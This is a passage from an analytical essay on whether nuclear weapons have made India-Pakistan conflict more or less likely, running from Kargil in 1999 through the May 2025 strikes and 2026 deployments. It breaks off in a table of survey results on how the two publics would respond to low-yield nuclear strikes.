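Pakistani leaders had believed for years that the bomb protected them from India's larger army. In 1987, during an Indian military exercise called Brasstacks, a Pakistani minister passed a nuclear threat to India's ambassador. In January 1990, Pakistan's foreign minister spoke to Indian leaders in terms they took as close to an ultimatum. The Kargil Committee found that Pakistanis believed their nuclear capability had held India back three times before the 1998 tests. On 12 April 1999, when his troops were already moving into Indian territory, Musharraf said in a speech that the chance of large-scale conventional war was virtually zero, but that proxy wars were very likely.

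The plan was older than the tests. Several Pakistani writers date it to the last years of General Zia-ul-Haq's rule, which ended in 1988, and Indian troops had noticed a Pakistani reconnaissance mission in the area in August 1997. The committee reasoned that if planning had begun by then, the tests of May 1998 were not very significant in themselves, because each country could already deter the other by 1990.

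Kapur gives the tests more weight. Through most of the 1990s Pakistan had only backed militants, but within a year of testing it sent its own army across the line. Jalil Jilani, the foreign ministry official, told Kapur that an open nuclear capability had made Pakistan feel "much less threatened". But Pakistan also got a new army chief in 1998. Musharraf had served for several years in the mountains north of the line and had commanded the special forces that tried and failed to take a pass at the Siachen Glacier, a disputed area held by India. With that background, he might have revived the plan even without the tests, and the timing alone is not enough to tell which change mattered more.

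Pakistan may have drawn the wrong lesson from Indian restraint in the 1990s. Successive Indian army chiefs told the Kargil Committee that using their larger army against Pakistan had not been a serious option for ten years, for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. Their troops were tied down in Sri Lanka, Punjab, the north-east and Kashmir, and the defence budget had shrunk. Pakistan waged a proxy war for nine years without being invaded, and the committee suspected that it credited its bomb for this, a belief that could encourage it to start a war even if the belief was false.

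Pakistan had also underestimated India before acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1965 its leaders accepted the advice of Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later prime minister, that India would not respond to an attack in Kashmir by crossing the international border, but India did. The committee lists similar misjudgments in 1947 and 1971, so Pakistan's hope in 1999 that India would keep the fighting local need not have come from nuclear theory.

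The tests probably mattered most for their effect on other governments. In June 1998 the United Nations Security Council condemned them in a resolution that also named Kashmir as a root cause of tension between the two countries. Pakistan wanted this kind of attention, but the committee thought Pakistani leaders may have seen the opportunity closing by early 1999. Indian forces were gaining ground against the militants in Kashmir, and progress in talks between Washington and New Delhi could have made nuclear alarm less useful to Pakistan. An operation that relied on a foreign-brokered ceasefire made more sense after the tests than before, even if Pakistan was no safer from invasion than it had been in 1990.

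### Which mechanism fits Kargil

The Kargil inquiry asked whether the 1998 tests had ruled out a major conventional war. It concluded, in a passage Krepon quotes, that there was still room to fight "up to a given threshold" and that Pakistan had exploited this margin. This finding supports the paradox in general but is compatible with both mechanisms.

The Kargil Committee called the operation "salami slicing", a Cold War term for taking pieces of territory too small for the victim to risk nuclear war over. This is the low-risk mechanism, and parts of the operation fit it. Pakistan chose a remote area, disguised its soldiers and thought it held the tactical advantage on the heights. But low nuclear risk would not have protected Pakistan if India sent large reinforcements to Kargil or invaded somewhere easier. The committee also reported that Pakistan tried to "conjure up" the prospect of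 escalation to nuclear war, which it would have had no reason to do if its safety depended on everyone thinking nuclear war unlikely.

The two mechanisms cannot both explain Pakistan's decision. In his April speech, Musharraf seemed to describe the low-risk mechanism, but he discussed only the chance of a large war starting, not how one would end. If he thought a large war almost impossible because India feared where it would lead, he was relying on the escalation-risk mechanism. That reading fits what Benazir Bhutto and Jilani told Kapur, and the warnings Pakistani officials gave once the fighting began.

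The escalation-risk mechanism therefore fits the attack better. It does not explain why Pakistan's generals thought India would give up on retaking the heights. That was an ordinary military misjudgment, though understandable because the positions were extremely hard to attack.

### Why India stayed on its side of the line

India's cabinet ordered its ground and air forces not to cross the Line of Control. This put India at a disadvantage because its infantry had to climb towards prepared positions at Kargil, whereas an attack across the line elsewhere could have met the Pakistanis on easier ground.

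Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, argues that nuclear deterrence is the most convincing reason the war stayed small. He says this claim would fail if either side kept pushing for military victory after nuclear signals had begun. On 30 May Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, warned that his country would use "any weapon in our arsenal" to defend its territory, although a spokesman denied two days later that he had meant nuclear weapons. India went on attacking for another eight weeks and rejected a Pakistani ceasefire proposal on 12 June. Nuclear danger therefore did not stop India from seeking victory at Kargil, and at most stopped it from seeking victory elsewhere.

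The timing also makes it unlikely that Pakistani threats caused the limit. India made the limit known when it decided to use air power, on 24 or 25 May, before Ahmad gave his warning and before Sharif made his first veiled reference to nuclear weapons on 27 May. Indian leaders may still have feared Pakistan's weapons even without a threat, as Kapur concluded.

Arzan Tarapore, a researcher at Stanford University, rejects that conclusion. In *Conditional restraint*, a 2023 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he attributes India's restraint to the specific strategic conditions of 1999 rather than to deterrence. He points out that while the first Indian operations were failing, the army prepared a large counteroffensive into Pakistan but was never ordered to launch it. He also told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that probably neither country had nuclear weapons ready for use in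 1999.

India's unused counteroffensive can support either side of the argument over whether nuclear weapons deterred it. Indian commanders evidently still considered an invasion possible, but the government held the army back, as a deterred government would. Even if Pakistan's weapons were not ready, Indian leaders could still have been deterred, because they had to act on what they feared. During the 1990 crisis, the prime minister had asked the head of the air force whether it could intercept Pakistani aircraft carrying nuclear weapons. According to the Kargil Committee, the air force chief replied that he could not guarantee it.

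Diplomacy is a more persuasive rival explanation. A serving officer told ThePrint that the 1998 tests had put India "in the doghouse", and that it was under pressure to show it could behave responsibly. India stayed on its own side of the line, which left Pakistan as the only country violating it, and foreign governments came to accept India's view. This explanation still involves nuclear weapons, but it depends on India's reputation rather than on fear of a Pakistani strike.

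CSEP (2022), a New Delhi think tank, reported on a seminar about Tarapore's argument at which one participant called India's restraint a culture dating from independence. Another replied that India had launched an offensive towards Lahore and Kasur in 1965 and had defied the United States in 1971. The second argument is stronger, because a constant culture cannot explain why India widened the 1965 war but kept the 1999 war narrow. Kargil also did not fully test India's restraint, because India began to win and Vajpayee never had to choose between crossing the Line of Control and losing the territory.

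Pakistan also held back. It opened no other fronts, and its air force did not contest India's control of the air. The airpower analyst Benjamin Lambeth, in his study for the Carnegie Endowment, attributes this restraint to the size of India's conventional forces. India had also gathered ships from both its fleets in the North Arabian Sea, where they could threaten to blockade the port of Karachi. Nuclear weapons are therefore not the obvious reason for Pakistan's restraint.

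### How the Kargil war ended

Pakistan withdrew because it was losing on the ground and could find no government to help it. There was some foreign support for an immediate ceasefire at first, but according to the Kargil Committee, this changed after Indian troops captured the peak of Tololing and it became clear that India meant to retake the whole area. The G8 and the European Union called on Pakistan to respect the Line of Control, and even China, its closest partner, advised a return to the earlier positions. The U.S. Congress began considering a resolution that recommended suspending international loans to Pakistan.

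Fear of nuclear war brought the United States into the crisis. Bruce Riedel, who worked on South Asia for President Bill Clinton, later wrote that American intelligence had picked up signs of Pakistani nuclear preparations. Sood notes that Musharraf denied having moved any nuclear weapons, as did India. When Sharif flew to Washington on 3 July to ask for help, Clinton told him to withdraw and offered only to take a "personal interest" in encouraging talks on Kashmir.

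Pakistan correctly expected a clash between nuclear powers to attract outsiders, but misjudged whose side they would take. According to Tellis, Fair and Medby (2001), in *Limited Conflicts Under the Nuclear Umbrella*, Pakistanis concluded that planned operations like Kargil were not an effective way to settle the dispute, though they may not have seen the episode as a complete failure. Indians learned that international attention could help them. In Pakistan, the quarrel over the defeat contributed to the October 1999 coup, in which the army removed Sharif.

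### The 2001–02 standoff

On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in New Delhi. India blamed two militant groups based in Pakistan, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, and demanded that Pakistan hand over twenty wanted men. It then sent about 500,000 troops to the border and the Line of Control, the largest mobilisation in its history. Pakistan mobilised in reply, and nearly a million soldiers faced each other in a standoff that lasted ten months.

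The link to Pakistan's government is weaker here than at Kargil, where its soldiers fought. Pakistan's support for militants does not show that it ordered this attack. Without knowing who approved the raid, we cannot say that nuclear weapons encouraged it. Nuclear weapons had a clearer influence on India's response.

V. P. Malik, the army chief during the Kargil war, and George Fernandes, the defence minister, had publicly made the case for limited war in January 2000. The mobilisation threatened such a war. Fernandes later told Kapur that it was a message to Pakistan that India would fight a conventional war if anything more happened.

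India's best chance to strike came in the first weeks, but its forces were not ready. Its reserve formations took more than a month to deploy, while Pakistan had shorter distances to cover and finished sooner. By the time India could attack, it had lost the advantage of surprise. On 12 January 2002 Musharraf, now president, condemned the attack and banned five militant groups, including the two that India blamed. The police detained more than 800 people the next day. The United States needed Pakistani troops on the Afghan border for its war against al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and Secretary of State Colin Powell soon arrived to calm the dispute.

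The second peak is a better test of why India held back. On 14 May three gunmen attacked an army camp at Kaluchak, in Jammu, and killed more than thirty people, most of them soldiers' relatives. India had threatened to go to war if there was another attack of this kind. Slow mobilisation cannot explain why India did not attack, because its troops had been in place for months. But Pakistan's troops had been in place too, so India could no longer expect a quick or easy success.

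Pakistan had meanwhile said when it would use nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who oversaw the arsenal, told two visiting Italian physicists that Pakistan would use it only if the state's existence were at stake. In April, Musharraf told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that Pakistan might use the bomb as a last resort. Between 25 and 28 May, Pakistan tested three ballistic missiles. An Indian spokesperson dismissed the tests as "antics" for a domestic audience.

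In private, Indian leaders took the danger more seriously. Brajesh Mishra, Vajpayee's national security adviser, later said they had been "fairly certain" Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if Indian troops crossed the border. In remarks Sood quotes, he called actual use uncertain and perhaps doubtful. But he also believed that crossing the line at any point was "bound" to bring all-out war. His views closely match the escalation-risk mechanism.

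Mishra's account is harder to reconcile with Kapur's claim that Indian leaders had grown confident about limited war. They expressed that confidence in 2000 and again in interviews in 2004, but they did not act on it in June 2002, when they had half a million men in position and a fresh provocation. Kapur lists nuclear risk as only one of several reasons for this restraint, alongside the loss of surprise, the conventional losses expected in a large war and the danger of angering Washington. Nobody has ranked these reasons convincingly, but Mishra's testimony makes it difficult to leave out nuclear risk.

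American diplomacy gave India a way to step back. In early June, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage obtained a promise from Musharraf to do his utmost to stop infiltration across the line "permanently", and announced it in India at the Indian government's request. India reopened its airspace to Pakistani aircraft, recalled its ships and, in October, began to withdraw its troops.

India's gains were modest. Sood reports that infiltration and firing across the line had fallen by 90 percent by late June, but Kapur found that infiltration was rising again by the middle of the year. India's home ministry counted 4,038 militant attacks in Jammu and Kashmir in 2002, about 11 percent fewer than the year before. Pakistan never handed over the twenty men. Sood estimates that the mobilisation cost India about $1.5 billion and counts 798 Indian casualties, although India never launched the war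 it had prepared for. A ceasefire along the line followed in November 2003 and held for five years.

### The origins of Cold Start

Kidwai said afterwards that India had failed because Pakistan's nuclear weapons cancelled out India's conventional advantage. Indian planners also saw that their army took too long to move, a problem they could fix. Bhonsle (2009), a retired Indian brigadier, traces the idea that became known as Cold Start back to Kargil and the lessons of the 2001–02 mobilisation.

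The idea was to replace the slow mobilisation of huge army corps with brigade-sized groups that could deploy quickly. They would make shallow, punitive attacks across the border, too limited to threaten Pakistan's survival, so that Pakistan would have little reason to respond with nuclear weapons. According to Sood, Indian officials made clear that the government had not adopted the plan.

With Cold Start, India tried to make limited retaliation more damaging without starting a full-scale war. Pakistan responded by trying to make even limited war more dangerous. It developed the Nasr, a nuclear missile with a range of only 70 kilometres, for use against troops on the battlefield, and adopted a policy of "full spectrum deterrence" against attacks at every level.

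Sood thinks this gave Pakistan more freedom to support attacks on India. That is true only if the threat deters India from responding. In the worked example above, a modest rise in the nuclear risk of limited fighting deterred the challenger instead. Battlefield nuclear weapons could therefore also make Pakistan's own provocations riskier.

### Mumbai, 2008

On 26 November 2008, ten members of Lashkar-e-Taiba landed in Mumbai by boat and attacked targets across the city for three days. Sood puts the death toll at 174, including twenty-six foreigners, six of them American. Indian forces killed nine of the attackers and captured the tenth.

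Lashkar-e-Taiba was almost certainly responsible. Indian intelligence recorded the gunmen talking to their handlers during the attack, and the recordings include the voice of Zakiur Rehman Lakhvi, whom Sood calls the mastermind. Sood regards the recordings and the prisoner as credible evidence that Pakistan's military intelligence agency, the Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), was also involved. He adds that the ISI had coordinated a suicide bombing that killed fifty-eight people at India's embassy in Kabul that July.

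The recordings show who directed the gunmen, but the surviving attacker probably knew little about who at the top had approved the operation. Even proof that ISI officers took part would not show that the army's commanders or the civilian government had agreed to it. Pakistan's newly elected government at first offered to send the head of the ISI to India to help the investigation, then withdrew the offer after the army objected, which suggests that the civilians had little control over the agency. If ISI officers did plan the attack, they may have counted on nuclear weapons to protect Pakistan from the consequences, but that is an inference from Pakistan's behaviour in earlier crises.

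India did not strike or repeat the mobilisation of 2001, though many people expected it to retaliate. Its government faced an election the following spring and did not want to look weak, and the foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, had said the military option remained open.

Sood later spoke to people who had been in Delhi at the time and found them divided. Some thought that Pakistan's policy of using nuclear weapons first if necessary had deterred India. Others said that India could not hit Lashkar-e-Taiba's headquarters and leaders without killing bystanders, so it relied on the United States to press Pakistan. The victims came from more than a dozen countries, which made international condemnation of Pakistan easier to organise. India also wanted to keep Pakistan under scrutiny by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against terrorist financing. Restraint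 would earn India credit with the governments whose help it needed.

By 3 December US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Admiral Mike Mullen, the top American military officer, were in the region, urging Pakistan to act against Lashkar-e-Taiba and India to hold back. Pakistan held their attention by suggesting that it might move troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Within days Pakistan detained Lakhvi and other Lashkar-e-Taiba leaders, and the crisis had eased by the end of December.

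The nuclear explanation for India's restraint is weaker for Mumbai than for 2002. Neither government did much nuclear signalling, and India's air force could not hit the right buildings, so it would have hesitated to attack even a Pakistan without nuclear weapons. But India needed a small, accurate strike partly because a wider war with Pakistan might turn nuclear. If it had been willing to accept a wider war, it could have bombed less precisely or sent in its army.

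Participants in the CSEP seminar suggested 2002 and 2008 as further cases for judging whether deterrence explains India's restraint. A sharper test is whether India stayed restrained as the other constraints loosened. India could buy more accurate weapons, and the United States would need Pakistan less once its war in Afghanistan ended, but Pakistan would keep its bomb. If the bomb had been the main restraint, India should have stayed cautious. Tarapore warned in 2023 that the conditions behind India's restraint at Kargil no longer applied. By then India had bombed a target inside Pakistan, at Balakot in 2019, although its government may simply have become less afraid of escalation.

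## Indian strikes inside Pakistan and Pakistani replies, 2016 to 2025

India became less cautious from 2016. It raided across the Line of Control that year after an attack on an army camp, and launched an air strike beyond Kashmir in 2019 after a suicide bombing. In 2025, after gunmen killed tourists, it fired missiles into Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan denied that the 2016 raids had happened, sent aircraft across the line after the 2019 strike, and in 2025 fought back until a ceasefire on the fourth day. But India never sent an army into Pakistan, and neither country used a nuclear weapon.

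### Uri, 2016

On 18 September 2016 four militants attacked an Indian army camp at Uri, in Kashmir, and killed nineteen soldiers. One battalion was replacing another, so the camp was unusually full and some of the men were in tents. Sood identifies the attackers as members of Jaish-e-Mohammed and takes their incendiary ammunition as a sign of advance planning and of help from Pakistani authorities. The ammunition is reasonable evidence that somebody had scouted the camp, but it does little to show who in Pakistan had approved the attack.

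Narendra Modi had become prime minister in 2014 promising a tougher foreign policy. His government considered isolating Pakistan diplomatically and giving notice on the Indus Waters Treaty, the 1960 agreement on sharing the region's main river system, but judged such steps inadequate. Its military options included precision missile strikes on distant camps and attempts to kill the militants' leaders. By 22 September it had chosen shallow raids on "launch pads", the places just across the Line of Control where militants gather before entering Indian territory. The regional army commander, D. S. Hooda, had expected politicians to want such an option after the next attack, so he already had teams trained and a list of targets ready.

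On the night of 28 September, five Indian teams crossed the Line of Control along a front of more than 150 kilometres. They returned before dawn without losing anyone. India's director general of military operations then told his Pakistani counterpart that the operation was over. India gave no death toll, and press guesses ranged from thirty to seventy militants killed. Pakistan denied there had been a raid and blamed the deaths of two of its soldiers that night on artillery fire across the line.

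Pakistan's denial kept the crisis small, because admitting that it had lost soldiers to an Indian raid would have put its government under pressure to hit back. India published no evidence that might have forced an admission. Neither side made nuclear threats, and the United States stayed out.

Indian soldiers had crossed the Line of Control on small raids before, but their government had kept quiet about it. After the Uri attack it announced the raids, as it had in June 2015 after a raid on Naga militants in Myanmar. The response to Uri is therefore better evidence that India had become willing to publicise such operations than that it would take new nuclear risks. But the publicity made it harder for Modi to do nothing after the next attack.

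### Balakot, 2019

The next major attack came on 14 February 2019, when an Indian Kashmiri drove a vehicle full of explosives into a convoy in Pulwama district. Sood puts the death toll at forty-six paramilitary troops. Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed responsibility within hours. India was less than two months from a general election, and the government promised to retaliate.

Early on 26 February 2019, twelve Indian Mirage 2000 jets entered Pakistani airspace, bombed a site near Balakot and left after about four minutes. Balakot is in Khyber-Pakhtunkhwa, a province outside the disputed territory of Kashmir. India said it had hit a Jaish-e-Mohammed training camp and stressed that this was not a military target. Pakistan said there was no camp and that the bombs had landed on a hillside.

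Pakistani aircraft crossed the Line of Control the next morning, and Indian fighters took off to meet them. An Indian pilot, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman, ejected from his damaged jet and landed on the Pakistani side. His capture embarrassed the Indian government.

Both countries then spoke of the nuclear danger, mostly to foreign officials. A Pakistani military spokesman noted that the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear weapons, had met. Pakistan's foreign secretary interrupted a briefing for the American, British and French ambassadors to tell them that India had moved a missile unit closer to the border. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, later wrote that Indian officials had told him Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack and that India was considering its own escalation. Pakistan's army chief told John Bolton, the national security adviser, that India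 had moved first. By Pompeo's account, American diplomats needed a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war.

Sood suspects some exaggeration. Indian and Pakistani officials also had a motive to sound alarmed, since this brings American pressure on the other side. But even if much of Pompeo's story is exaggerated, it suggests that a four-minute air raid could start a nuclear scare within two days.

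Returning the pilot gave both governments a way to end the crisis. India demanded his immediate return, which Pakistan could easily grant, and Prime Minister Imran Khan announced his release on 28 February as a "peace gesture". Modi then told voters that Indian pressure had worked. The retired general Khalid Kidwai claimed that Pakistan's reply had "restored strategic stability". He seems to have meant that India could no longer feel free to strike, which is different from saying that fighting was unlikely to turn nuclear.

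### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed twenty-six civilians near Pahalgam, a resort in Indian-held Kashmir, after picking out Hindus among the tourists. The Resistance Front, a group with ties to Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed responsibility and later retracted the claim. India blamed Pakistan, which called the attack a false-flag operation and asked for an international investigation. Sood cites no evidence for India's accusation comparable to the recordings of the Mumbai gunmen and their handlers.

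India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty the next day, closed the main land crossing and cancelled visas. Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian flights and called the suspension of the treaty an act of war.

In the early hours of 7 May India attacked nine sites in twenty-five minutes, in what it called Operation Sindoor. The targets included the headquarters of Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed in Pakistan's Punjab province. India used air-launched missiles, guided bombs and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target. It claimed to have killed a hundred terrorists. Pakistan said that India had hit six places and killed thirty-one civilians. Pakistan also claimed to have shot down five Indian aircraft. Indian officials denied this, but General Anil Chauhan, then India's most senior officer, acknowledged later that month that India had lost some jets.

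India told Pakistan that it had avoided military targets and that the operation was over unless Pakistan escalated. Sood thinks both governments could have stopped there, with India claiming to have punished terrorists and Pakistan claiming to have blunted the attack. Pakistan chose to retaliate, and over the next three nights the two sides exchanged drones and long-range missiles while their aircraft stayed in their own airspace. Shelling across the Line of Control killed civilians on both sides.

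The fighting escalated sharply on the night of 9 May. Pakistan claimed to have struck twenty-six Indian targets, and India admitted limited damage to equipment and personnel at four air force stations. On the morning of 10 May India attacked nine Pakistani airfields, from Skardu in the north to Jacobabad in the south, along with three air defence units. Its weapons included BrahMos and Scalp cruise missiles. A ceasefire took effect at 5 p.m. that day, after about eighty-seven hours of fighting.

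*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, assesses that some of the air and missile bases India hit have nuclear missions. Sood reports that American observers and Pakistani sources dispute India's claims that it struck bases hosting nuclear assets. Both accounts may be right, because Pakistan is thought to store its warheads apart from the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. But a Pakistani commander under attack could not be sure that India was only trying to damage a runway.

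Nuclear signalling was quieter in 2025 than in 2019, even though the fighting was much heavier. Sood found only one real episode. On 8 May the US vice president, JD Vance, said the war was "fundamentally none of our business". Within a day American officials saw signs of more strikes and heard reports that Pakistan was scheduling a meeting of its National Command Authority. Vance called Modi to warn of a "dramatic escalation", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Pakistan's army chief. On 10 May Pakistan's defence minister said no such meeting had taken place. Nobody has shown that Pakistan planted the report, but the episode fits Kapur's argument that nuclear danger draws in outsiders.

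The two countries still disagree about who wanted to stop. President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either of them did. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two militaries had arranged it themselves. Trump has since claimed to have prevented "a bad nuclear war" (quoted in Yusuf and Zeb, 2026, *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*). Sood's account of the signalling gives that claim little support, though nobody can know where another week of strikes on air bases would have led.

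Chauhan, by then retired, said in Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026) that India had more waves of strikes planned when Pakistan asked for a ceasefire. Munir Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador to the United Nations, gave the opposite account in Geo News' *War is not an option* (2026), writing that India asked Washington for urgent help once it saw that Pakistan would keep answering at higher levels. Chauhan also said Pakistan wanted to stop because it believed its own strikes had succeeded. If he is right, Pakistan did not learn from the fighting to be more careful next time.

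### A weaker shield or a bolder India

The low-risk mechanism predicts India's strikes fairly well. India has the stronger forces, and it attacks when it believes it can stay below the point at which Pakistan would use nuclear weapons. This is close to what Snyder expected of a state that thinks nuclear escalation is unlikely, except that India was retaliating and did not try to take territory.

The escalation-risk mechanism still helps to explain why the strikes were limited. India sent no armoured divisions across the border after Uri, Pulwama or Pahalgam, and after its first strikes in 2025 it kept its aircraft inside India. Fear that a large war would turn nuclear is a good explanation for this restraint, although Pakistan's army would also slow an invasion and inflict heavy losses. India's behaviour changed at the lower end of the scale of force, from no military reply after Mumbai to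 limited strikes after these later attacks.

The worked example used earlier shows why it is hard to say what caused this change. There, a limited reply recovered something worth 5 to the defender at an ordinary cost of 1. Suppose the risk that limited fighting turns nuclear is 0.5%, which equals an expected loss of 5. The reply is then worth 5 − 1 − 5 = −1, and the defender does nothing. Three different changes would make it strike:

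| What changes | Value of a limited reply |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 − 1 − 5 = −1 |
| The defender now puts the nuclear risk at 0.1% | 5 − 1 − 1 = +3 |
| Better weapons recover 8 instead of 5 | 8 − 1 − 5 = +2 |
| The defender values the same result at 10 | 10 − 1 − 5 = +4 |

In the first of these cases, Pakistan's nuclear shield has weakened. In the other two, the danger is as great as before, but India accepts it because it expects to gain more. The gain would be votes, revenge or fewer future attacks rather than territory, but India would weigh it against the danger in the same way. An outsider cannot tell from the air strike alone which case applies.

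There is good evidence that India's weapons improved. Some officials in 2008 thought the country could not hit Lashkar-e-Taiba's headquarters without killing bystanders. In 2025 it attacked that headquarters with guided weapons, although the civilian deaths Pakistan reported suggest that it still could not avoid killing bystanders. The political value of striking also rose. Modi had presented himself as bolder than his predecessors, and in 2019 he faced an election. Foreign disapproval, which had mattered a great deal at Kargil, was weaker. Sood notes that neither the United States nor other Western countries criticised India's use of force in 2016.

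It is harder to judge whether Indian leaders also came to see less nuclear danger. Supporters of the Modi government said after Balakot that it had called Pakistan's nuclear bluff, but whether it had depends on what Pakistan had threatened. In 2002 Kidwai said that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if its existence were at stake, and a few bombs near Balakot did not threaten its existence. India did disprove the broader claim that Pakistan's nuclear posture could deter Indian attacks of every size.

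The 2019 scare suggests that India had become more willing to take risks. If Indian officials meant what they told Pompeo, they believed for some hours that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack, yet in 2025 the same government hit more targets, deeper inside Pakistan. They may also have concluded from 2019 that such scares pass quickly. But India still telephoned Pakistan after its opening strikes in 2025 and avoided military targets until Pakistan had retaliated, precautions it would have had less reason to take if it no longer believed in Pakistan's nuclear threshold.

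On balance, Pakistan's nuclear weapons deter small Indian strikes less than they used to, mainly because India has better weapons and more to gain politically from using them. They may deter an invasion as well as ever, since India has not tested that. Mumbai left open whether the bomb was the main thing preventing limited strikes. It probably was not, because India became bolder as its other constraints loosened.

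It is less clear whether the strikes have deterred anyone. The Pulwama attack came less than two and a half years after the Uri raids, and the Pahalgam attack came six years after the Balakot strike. Sood concludes that India cannot claim to have changed Pakistan's strategic behaviour. The longer second gap might be a sign of deterrence, but three attacks are too few to establish a trend, particularly when it is uncertain how far Pakistan's government controlled them.

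### The two doctrines since May 2025

In a speech on 12 May 2025, Modi said that India had only paused Operation Sindoor and would treat a terrorist attack as an act of war. He said India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail" and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. Sood reads these statements as a warning to Pakistan's military that India's next response may not be limited to terrorist targets. Outlook India's *What India's Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (2026) described the Indian government as still stressing deterrence in August 2026 and leaving less room for talks.

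India's nuclear policy is more restrained than Pakistan's. Since 2003 India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, except in retaliation for a chemical or biological attack. It also refuses to distinguish between battlefield and strategic nuclear weapons, so if Pakistan fired a small nuclear missile at Indian troops, India would treat it like any other nuclear attack.

Pakistan makes no such promise. Its full spectrum deterrence covers conventional as well as nuclear threats, and Pakistan deliberately keeps its threshold for nuclear use vague. Akram links this to a policy he calls "quid pro quo plus", under which Pakistan responds to each Indian attack by escalating one step. He says Pakistan has since built a force of conventional Fatah missiles that can reach military sites throughout India, and has visibly separated its nuclear command from its other forces.

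Those two changes could make nuclear use less likely at the start of a crisis, because Pakistan would have more non-nuclear ways to reply and India would be less likely to mistake a conventional launch for a nuclear one. They could also make both governments more willing to start fighting. India has promised to respond to terrorism with force, and Pakistan has promised to go one step beyond whatever India does, but neither policy sets a limit on escalation. Akram expects a new war to start at the level the last one reached, cruise missile strikes on air bases.

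India's promise also lets militants start a war. A group acting without orders from Pakistan's army could commit an attack that Modi has said he will treat as an act of war by a state. He could decide that the evidence was too weak, but after making this promise in two elections, that would hurt him politically.

Most of the paths to nuclear use that Akram describes involve mistakes. One side might accidentally hit the other's nuclear forces, misread a conventional missile as a nuclear one, or lose control of a field commander. He calls India's use of BrahMos irresponsible because, he says, the missile can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Kristensen and Korda do not list it among India's nuclear forces, but Pakistani officers would have to act on what they believed about it. Akram also has a reason to stress these dangers, because if the escalation-risk mechanism is right, Pakistan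 is safer when India thinks a war would be hard to control.

### Tension and new deployments in 2026

No crisis on the scale of May 2025 had followed by late November 2026. The Indus Waters Treaty was still suspended in June, when India dismissed a threat by Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, to go to war over water (The Week, *'Desperate diversion'*, 2026). On 18 July Indian troops fought for about two hours in the Rajouri sector of the Line of Control against men whom Indian sources described as terrorists trying to cross. The Indian channel NDTV called this the first major breach of the ceasefire since Operation Sindoor, according to Kunitsyna (2026) in the Russian outlet Vesti. On 16 November Indian soldiers opened fire after noticing suspicious movement in Poonch district (IANS, *Army opens fire after suspicious movement along LoC in J&K's Poonch*, 2026). Neither incident led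 to strikes across the border.

Kristensen and Korda estimate that India had about 190 nuclear warheads in January 2026, up from 180 a year earlier, and that Pakistan still had about 170. For the first time, they counted some of India's warheads as deployed. They think, with "considerable uncertainty", that India may have begun to put about twelve warheads on one submarine during occasional patrols. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the press release for its yearbook, likewise said only that India "may" now deploy a few warheads in peacetime.

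Experts had long assumed that India stored its warheads apart from its missiles. But a submarine on patrol has to carry complete weapons to retaliate after an attack on India. India has also been putting land-based missiles into sealed canisters, which suggests that some of these may carry their warheads in peacetime too.

Pakistani officials treated SIPRI's estimate as proof that India had changed its nuclear posture. StratNews Global, an Indian news site, quoted Zahir Kazmi, an arms control adviser at the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's arsenal. He said SIPRI had confirmed his view that India had abandoned its "recessed, de-mated posture" and was moving to operational deployment. Akram went further, arguing that India's no-first-use promise was not credible because warheads ready for launch would let it strike first.

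The submarine only weakly supports that argument. Kristensen and Korda credit Pakistan with 126 land-based nuclear launchers and 36 nuclear-capable aircraft, far more than twelve warheads could be expected to destroy. The submarine's missiles have a range of about 700 kilometres, so it would also have to come fairly close to Pakistan. Its obvious use is to survive an attack and retaliate. Pakistan would have more reason to worry about land-based missiles with their warheads already fitted, because India could launch them with less visible preparation.

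If submarines make India's arsenal safer, Snyder's reasoning implies that India should become less inhibited about limited war. But India was presumably not yet sending warheads to sea in 2016 and 2019, so submarines cannot have encouraged its strikes in those years. They also may not be aimed mainly at Pakistan, since they are part of India's investment in longer-range weapons that can reach China.

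### Would smaller nuclear weapons hold India back?

Pakistan's short-range Nasr missile is meant to make its nuclear threat easier to believe. The idea is that India might doubt Pakistan would destroy a city over a border battle, but would more readily believe it would use a small weapon against troops. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Pakistan has twenty-four Nasr launchers, with one warhead for each.

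Koch, Karl and Wells (2026) studied how the two publics might react to such weapons in *Testing the Firebreak*. The firebreak is the line between conventional and nuclear war. In February and March 2023, pollsters interviewed 2,000 adults in Pakistan at home and 4,155 in India by telephone. The pollsters described a fight over Kashmir that began when the rival country attacked a military base there. The respondent's own army fought back, and the rival then struck a second base, in rural Punjab for Pakistanis and rural Gujarat for Indians.

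The researchers randomly told respondents that the second strike was either conventional or low-yield nuclear, with the same number of casualties in both cases. Respondents, also randomly split into three groups, then had to choose a reply. The first group could choose a conventional or a low-yield nuclear strike, again with equal casualties. The second could also choose a high-yield nuclear strike that would kill several times as many people. The third had the same three options, along with a vivid description of what each weapon does to people and their surroundings.

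Most respondents chose a nuclear reply. When the only alternative was a conventional strike, about 61% of Pakistanis and 59% of Indians preferred the low-yield nuclear weapon. The table shows approximate results for respondents who had three choices. The main results cover only those who correctly remembered the type of weapon the rival had used, but including everyone else did not change the overall pattern.

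| Preferred reply | Pakistanis after a conventional strike | Pakistanis after a low-yield nuclear strike | Indians after either strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 51% | 24% | about 30% |
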